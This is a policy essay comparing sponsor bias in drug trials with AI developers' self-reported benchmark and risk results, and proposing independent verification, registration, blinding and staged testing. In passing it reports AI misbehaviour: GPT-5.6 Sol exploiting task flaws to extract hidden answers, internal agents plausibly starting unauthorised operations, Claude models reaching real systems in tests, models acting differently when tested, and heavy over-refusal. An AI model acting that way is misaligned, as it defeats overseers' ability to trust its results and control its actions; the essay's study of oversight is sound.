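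In the best-documented case, Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's organisers let some companies test several unreleased models in private and publish a score only for the one they preferred. In the run-up to Llama 4's release in 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March. Academic laboratories tested none in that period, and may not have known they could.

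Luck inflates the best of many scores even more than the better of two. If all the versions are equally good, each score has a standard error s, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, then

expected best score = true score + c × s,

where c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so s was about 11 points. With 27 identical versions, the best score would on average be about 22 points too high. That difference is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an equal opponent, but it can move a model up several places.

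They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Part of this gap may be real, and choosing the version that users like better is a sensible way to develop a product. The problem is publishing the same score that was used to choose it. If the company recalculated that version's score from new votes alone, the part due to luck would disappear on average.

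Nobody outside Meta and the Arena's organisers knows how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. Most of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, so they also have an interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical models doesn't depend much on their judgement, but readers should still be as cautious about a competitor's criticism as about a developer's praise of its own model.

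### Generous conclusions

A company can report a result accurately and then describe it too favourably. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others (95% interval 0.70 to 0.98). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in animal studies without industry money, but 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the other 28. With so few studies, this difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

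Companies can also choose where to put an unwelcome result. Heres and colleagues describe reports that gave favourable findings in detail but mentioned unfavourable ones in a sentence at the end or left them out. This matters because many doctors read only the abstract.

The launch announcement is the AI counterpart of the abstract. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a step change in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the evidence was much stronger for exploiting them. Someone who read only the claim would not have known this. Nobody appears to have systematically checked, as Cochrane did for drug studies, how often AI developers' conclusions go beyond their results.

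### Why standard quality checks miss this

Sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor even though they are often well run. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the assignment or followed patients up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

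Most of these checks test whether a trial measured something accurately. They can't easily detect that the company chose an unhelpful question or left four other trials unpublished. A trial can be perfectly randomised and still compare a new drug with an excessive dose of an old one. Likewise, an AI report can have thousands of questions, narrow margins of error and public code even if the developer ran the predecessor with a poor harness or selected the best of 27 versions.

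Some of the causes may also be too subtle for more detailed checks to catch. Oostrom tested whether dosage, trial length, enrolment and patient characteristics explained the sponsorship effect, and estimated that together they accounted for only 4% of it. But the interval around that estimate extends to 45%, and the data omitted some factors a company can influence, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

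Independent evidence can also be weak. The trials without company funding that Heres and colleagues reviewed had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and many independent trials are too small to find real differences. Companies also know their own drugs well. Similarly, AI developers know which settings suit their models and can afford large tests, so their figures may be more informative than a small study by outsiders, even if they are biased.

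### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A sponsor's influence can begin before anyone runs a test. Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had exceeded 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known this.

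Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some problems back to check the results. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers could not take the arrangement into account until Epoch disclosed it. Undisclosed funding is a familiar problem in medicine, where 37% of the statin trials that Bero and colleagues examined named no source of funding.

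When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%. That was a gain of about 8 points over the earlier best of 2%, instead of the 23 points implied by OpenAI's December score. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was dishonest, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. Someone who bought access to o3 because of the December score would still have been disappointed.

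Funding also doesn't determine what an evaluator concludes. Epoch later judged that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than GPT-5.5, which was made by Epoch's former sponsor, OpenAI.

### When danger sells and when safety does

A drug company almost always wants its product to look both effective and safe. An AI developer's interests are less consistent, because some of the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous. A security company may buy a model because it can break into software, while a regulator may want to restrict it for the same reason.

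| What the developer wants | Most convenient finding | How biased testing could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| To sell the new model | A large gain over the predecessor | Test the predecessor with poor settings, or publish only the best run |
| To release it without costly safeguards | Little dangerous capability, or little added risk | Make little effort to elicit dangerous abilities, or choose a very capable comparator |
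| To attract attention through a warning | An alarming new ability | Publish the most dramatic demonstration without running the predecessor |

Medical research provides little evidence of how large sponsor bias is in claims about risk. Cochrane found only four papers that compared results on harms. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could make such results more or less likely. Applying the figure of 1.27 for effectiveness to a system card's safety claims would therefore be a mistake.

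Both incentives can apply to the same document. In the system card for Mythos Preview, staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, which was good advertising. Anthropic also concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of research, which kept the model below a threshold in its safety policy. Both claims can be true, but the second deserves more scrutiny than it would if Anthropic had nothing to lose by crossing the threshold, especially as it relies partly on staff judgements that outsiders can't check.

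An admission that goes against the developer's interest is usually stronger evidence. Take a model that is equally likely to add serious risk or not, and a developer that wants to look safe. If the risk is absent, the developer reports "no serious added risk" 95% of the time. If the risk is present, it still says so 60% of the time. After such a report, the probability that the model adds no serious risk is

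0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%,

which is not much better than the 50% that the reader started with. If the developer does report serious added risk, the probability that the risk is real is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%.

Now suppose warnings bring publicity, so the developer issues one 50% of the time when the risk is real and 25% of the time when it isn't. The probability that a warning is correct falls to 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. The same warning is now much weaker evidence because the developer has something to gain from issuing it.

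How much a warning costs the developer therefore matters. By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, but it also received a great deal of attention, and restricting access to a product can make it more desirable. It is hard to say which of these opposing incentives was stronger. Tests by other organisations were much more useful than arguments about motives, and they largely supported the claim about exploits.

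OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" raises the same difficulty. The rating advertised the model's power, but it also placed the model in the most dangerous category of OpenAI's own framework. Anthropic had less to gain from raising its assessment of alignment risk. Few customers would choose a model because it is more likely to act against its developer's intentions.

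Readers can sometimes detect a conflict of interest by comparing how hard a developer tried across its documents. If the launch announcement gives a hacking score from an adapted harness and 100 million tokens, and the risk assessment uses a simple harness and 2.5 million, the developer has put more effort into measuring the same ability for customers than for regulators. There may be a good reason, such as keeping the risk test comparable with earlier ones, but the developer should explain it and report the higher score in both places.

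## How independent verification could work

Outside testers can correct for a developer's interest in the result if they don't depend on the developer. METR was only partly independent when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026. Donors support METR's work, and it used its own tasks and reached its own conclusions. But OpenAI supplied the model, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. METR (2026) reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

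### Six parts of independence

How independent a test is depends on the answers to six questions.

- Who chooses the tester? A developer can pick one it expects to be lenient, or avoid one that was strict last time.
- Who pays? A tester that needs the next contract has a reason to please the client.
- Who designs the test? The designer can choose tasks on which the new model looks good, or safe.
- Who runs it? Whoever runs the test decides how hard to work on each model's settings and which failed runs to discard.
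- What access does the tester get? A tester limited to the public product can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it.
- Who may publish? A developer that can block a report can hide the results it dislikes.

Good answers to five of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the sixth. Suppose outsiders test ten new models and find that three are riskier than their predecessors, and the developers block those three reports. The seven published reports are all accurate, but readers see only reassuring results.

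### Rerunning tests, checking records and reviewing reasoning

Outsiders can verify a claim in three ways, each of which catches different mistakes. For example, a developer might report that its old model scored 52% on a hacking test and its new one scored 53%, and conclude that the release adds little risk.

If the old model scored 42% but somebody copied the figure wrongly, an outsider can find the mistake by checking the developer's records. If the new model would have scored 65% with a larger token budget, the records will look fine, and the outsider has to rerun the test with better settings. If both scores are right but the test doesn't measure the skills that attackers need, rerunning it will only confirm the scores, so the outsider has to review the developer's reasoning.

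Checking records is the cheapest of the three when software has already logged every run. If 5% of the transcripts contain a serious scoring error, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The auditor has to draw the sample and has to know that the developer has handed over every run. Otherwise, the developer could run the test ten times and submit only the transcripts of the best attempt.

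Drug regulators mainly check a company's records and reasoning. The FDA seldom repeats a company's trial, but it can reanalyse the data on individual patients and inspect the hospitals that treated them. It can do this because the law gives it access to the data and companies need its approval to sell a drug. Most AI testers have no legal right to a developer's data, and developers don't need their approval to release a model.

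### Existing arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who designed the test | Who ran it | Access beyond the public product | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview | AISI | AISI | A model closed to the general public | AISI published its results |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | METR | Raw reasoning, and a version that doesn't refuse | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
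| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | SecureBio | Filters off, and a version that doesn't refuse | SecureBio published its results |
| ExploitBench results for Claude models | University and company researchers | Anthropic | All results and transcripts | Results on the benchmark's website |
| Cross-tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The rival developer | The rival developer | Some safeguards relaxed | Each company published its findings |
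| METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unpublished evidence | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto |
| METR's assessment of four developers | METR | METR | Internal models and raw reasoning | METR, but companies could redact or withdraw |

In every row, taking part was voluntary for the developer.

Government institutes have public funding and design their own tests. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and in November they reported its results beside those of the version it replaced. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it also reported each model's number of runs and token budget, which weren't always equal. At the full budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten runs at the main network simulation, while Opus 4.5 had five. Because AISI disclosed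 this, readers know to give Opus 4.5's average less weight.

The US government has become more involved in model releases, but less openly. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Classified results can help officials make better decisions, but the public can't use them to check a developer's claims about its new model.

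Private testers have found problems that developers had a chance to fix. SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, led OpenAI to replace a version that hardly refused any requests in a DNA-screening test. Earlier in the year, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio also compared the new model with GPT-5.5, which scored about nine percentage points lower on a test of specialist biological knowledge.

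Irregular, which measured the large gain in hacking ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments. Such work gives a commercial tester experience that few others have, but the tester could lose clients if it reports results they dislike.

For ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues checked the records of Anthropic's runs, and they say they received all the results and transcripts. The test's design limited Anthropic's ability to favour its new model, because every model had the same harness and number of turns, software marked the results, and a separate scan looked for cheating. The check would have been much weaker if Anthropic had chosen the settings for each model.

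OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. A competitor has the skill and computing power for such work, and little reason to flatter the other company's product. But two companies that expect to test each other again may be lenient.

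### What reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public example of outsiders reviewing a developer's reasoning concerns Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that this model and weaker ones posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

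METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in this survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a chance of 1% or 49%.

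Five of the 16 participants initially answered differently. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate summary was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. Anthropic was expected to correct this, and METR published one review of the original text and another that assumed the correction. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original, which is good practice because readers can see what the reviewers changed.

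METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but didn't think the report's evidence was enough to support it. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer assessing a model before its release can't draw on evidence from public use.

METR began the official review on 6 March, finished both versions on 27 April and published them on 8 May, about nine weeks after it started. Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and a general right to veto publication, but used neither. METR had previously reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, including unredacted drafts, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

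Anthropic's current policy gives reviewers better terms. They may publish anything, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days, about half the time METR needed.

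Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it can request a review itself (Anthropic, 2026). This separates the choice of reviewer from the executives whose decisions are under review. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the trust had not requested a review for the August 2026 risk report, and says it should at least do so next time.

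Unless someone requests a review, the policy requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold. The policy also requires a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but that reviewer does not judge whether the risk assessments were right.

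### Testers who need to be invited back

Anthropic's policy advises against reviewers whose success depends entirely on developers continuing to work with them. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. METR's broadest assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI sharing their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

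The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could redact non-public information about itself and could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

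That last choice matters for marginal risk because a developer may justify a release by saying that a rival's model is just as dangerous. METR was one of the few outsiders with access to both companies' models. If testers avoid comparing rivals' models to keep their access, the public has to rely on what each developer says about the other.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws generally requires a developer to compare a new model with its predecessor.

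Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt if they can't find a suitable evaluator after a serious search, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second exemption is the code's only reward for comparing a model with an earlier one, and it lets developers skip the outside test based on their own comparison. It would be better for an outsider to confirm the comparison, which would take much less work than a full evaluation.

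Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could probably use these powers to test two successive models together, but it is not required to.

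California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law excludes risks from information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). For dangerous information, this is in effect a baseline without modern AI, so a developer can't excuse a new model by pointing out that the last one gave the same answers.

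SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to claim its model is no riskier than the last one could therefore face a penalty if it had no reasonable basis for the claim. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties after amendments brought it closer to California's law. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI and founded an AI auditing institute, discusses the weaknesses of both laws and argues for auditing whole companies rather than single models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

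Congress is considering stronger rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July with Representative Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill would also replace differing state rules with one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A compliance audit checks whether a company has done what its framework and the law require, so it would cover a comparison with the predecessor only if either called for one.

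An earlier discussion draft would have given the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, the power to license auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that CAISI could have revoked the licence of an auditor that failed to stay independent or used obsolete methods. Auditors would also have judged whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which goes well beyond checking compliance.

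Senator Maria Cantwell wants the federal government to have a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### Appointing and paying the tester

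Independent testers can start comparing two models without new laws, but the procedure would be much stronger if they had a legal right of access. The first decision is who appoints the tester.

The best evidence on independent verification comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

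AI developers could do something similar. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start, so that no tester depends on one client. But the Forum is an industry group, so an outside body such as CAISI, AISI or the EU's AI Office should choose the testers. A developer could object to a tester only over a conflict of interest.

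Some risks may have only two or three qualified testers, which leaves little room for random assignment. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which include the UK, the US and the EU, are working on shared methods that could help more organisations qualify (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Until then, testers have to set priorities. The AI Security Institute summarises advice from its French counterpart to begin with the tests most relevant to a decision. A comparison that could change the safeguards on a release should come before one that would only add another result to the report.

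### Keeping the predecessor available

Testers can't compare two models if one of them is no longer available. Generic drug testing had a related problem in the late 1980s, when investigators found that some American manufacturers had secretly submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of their own copy. Laboratories that compare a generic drug with the original now have to keep samples of both for at least five years, so that the FDA can check what they tested.

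An AI developer could likewise keep its last few leading models, with their harnesses and settings, and make them available to testers on request. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving a model is cheap, and although keeping it running for the public is expensive, testers need it running for only a few weeks at a time. They also need a version of each model without safeguards.

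The developer would still run both models on its own servers, so testers need a way to detect a substitution. The developer can register a cryptographic hash of each model, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The hash doesn't prove which model is answering, so testers should also ask each model the same questions at the start and end of the test and look for changes in the answers. After release, they can buy ordinary access under another name and repeat some of the questions.

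Brundage calls the wider danger the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

### Registering the comparison

Before anyone runs the new model, the tester should register a short plan. It should give the exact version of each model, the tasks, the settings and token budgets, the number of runs, the margin, and how to score refusals and cheating.

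METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the plan should specify the scoring rule. The model often exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. METR's usual rule counts these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

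METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If the predecessor never cheated and had a horizon of ten hours, the new model's horizon would be 13% longer under the usual rule and at least 27 times as long under the most generous one. A tester that picked the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose how large a gain to report.

The margin determines how many tasks the tester needs. When both models attempt every task and are equally good, the number is approximately

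n = 7.85 × s / m²,

where m is the margin and s is the share of tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. In the earlier 200-task example, s was 44 out of 200, or 0.22. Ruling out an increase of 10 percentage points would then take about 173 tasks, and ruling out 5 points would take about 690. For 3 points it would take about 1,920. This is a lot of tasks, but it is far more practical than the 7,300 people that a trial with the same 3-point margin would need.

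The developer shouldn't choose the margin alone, because a wide margin makes the test easier to pass. A regulator could set it for each type of risk. Until one does, the tester could propose a margin and publish its reasons.

Developers may object that a public plan would reveal an unreleased model. The US trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, handles a similar concern by delaying publication of entries for some medical devices not yet on the market. An AI registry could record the plan and its date immediately, then publish the plan on the day the model is released or after six months, whichever comes first.

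Registration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine reported exactly the planned outcomes. Together, the others left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. The registry should therefore require each report to list every departure from the plan.

### Running both models blind

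The tester should run both models under code names and in random order, on tasks that are new to the developer and both models. Knowing which model is which may influence the engineers who adjust the harness and the people who mark open-ended answers. Blinding also matters when someone has to decide whether the model or a technical fault caused a run to fail. Models sometimes mention their own names, so software should remove those names from the answers.

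Running the old and new models in random order helps prevent changes made during the test from being mistaken for differences between the models. If the tester runs the old model in the first week, fixes a fault in the harness, and then runs the new model in the second week, the fix will look like progress.

Time is the hardest constraint. Running both models once on each of 690 tasks requires 1,380 runs, which would take METR roughly two or three weeks at its usual pace. Developers often have only days. The tester can save time by running the predecessor on every task before the new model is ready, then repeating a random fifth of those runs alongside the new model's. If the repeated runs match the earlier ones, only about 830 runs remain for the period before release. This protects less than a fully random order, but the repeated runs would reveal a large change in the predecessor's results.

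A staged release gives testers more time. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and before its general release. Developers could make general release depend on the results of tests done in this period.

The tasks are hard to keep private because every run sends them to the developer's servers. A contract can bar the developer from storing the tasks or training on them, and a tester can check for leaks by writing some new tasks each time. If a new model gains 12 points on reused tasks and only 4 on new ones, the tester should suspect that the old tasks have leaked and rely on the new ones.

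Outside testing also creates security risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four cases in which Claude models reached real systems, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The requirement is reasonable, and a simple first step would be to run a harmless program in the test environment to see whether it can reach the internet. But a developer could use strict conditions to exclude a critical tester, so an independent body should set them.

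### Publishing whatever the result

The tester should publish the comparison by a date fixed in the plan, whatever the result. The developer could have a week to point out errors and sensitive details, about as long as METR gave the four companies to comment on its draft. If the tester and developer disagree about a redaction, a government institute could decide. The report should mark every redaction, and the registry should record when a developer withdraws from a test.

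Most of this need not help attackers. AISI describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of how they got past safeguards.

In medicine, deadlines alone have not ensured that trial results are reported. US law requires the results of many trials to appear on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for breaking the rule. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials they checked had met the deadline and 64% had reported results at all. The FDA had not yet fined anyone. An AI registry could avoid depending on fines by having the tester send it the results directly and publishing them automatically.

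### Following with a trial of people

The automated comparison can be ready around the time of release, but it can't measure uplift. Drug regulators face a similar choice when a drug for a serious disease has so far improved only a surrogate measure, such as tumour size. The FDA can approve the drug early and require a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. Companies often finished these trials late, and since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the trial be under way before approval.

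An AI developer could make the same commitment for a model whose release it can reverse. The trial team would recruit participants and choose the tasks before release, then compare how well people perform with the new model, its predecessor and web search. If people did better with the new model by more than the registered margin, the developer would have to tighten the safeguards as it had specified beforehand. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to take place before the developer releases the weights.

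Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, the 768-person trial described earlier would cost about $9.5 million. The actual figure would probably be lower because many of the costs are fixed. If five developers split the cost of two such trials a year, each would pay at most $3.8 million a year.

Finding people to run the trials is harder. A piece written for METR about the 153-person trial describes skilled staff, especially in operations, as the main shortage. It suggests that if decision-makers needed constant evidence, a team could run one continuous trial, with new participants joining throughout and each new model added on release.

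In medicine, a platform trial tests a series of treatments without a new study for each. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested COVID-19 treatments this way on tens of thousands of patients. In an AI version, a new model would enter while its predecessor was still in the trial, and researchers would compare only people who had joined during the same period. Improvements in search engines or in people's skill with AI would then affect every group alike.
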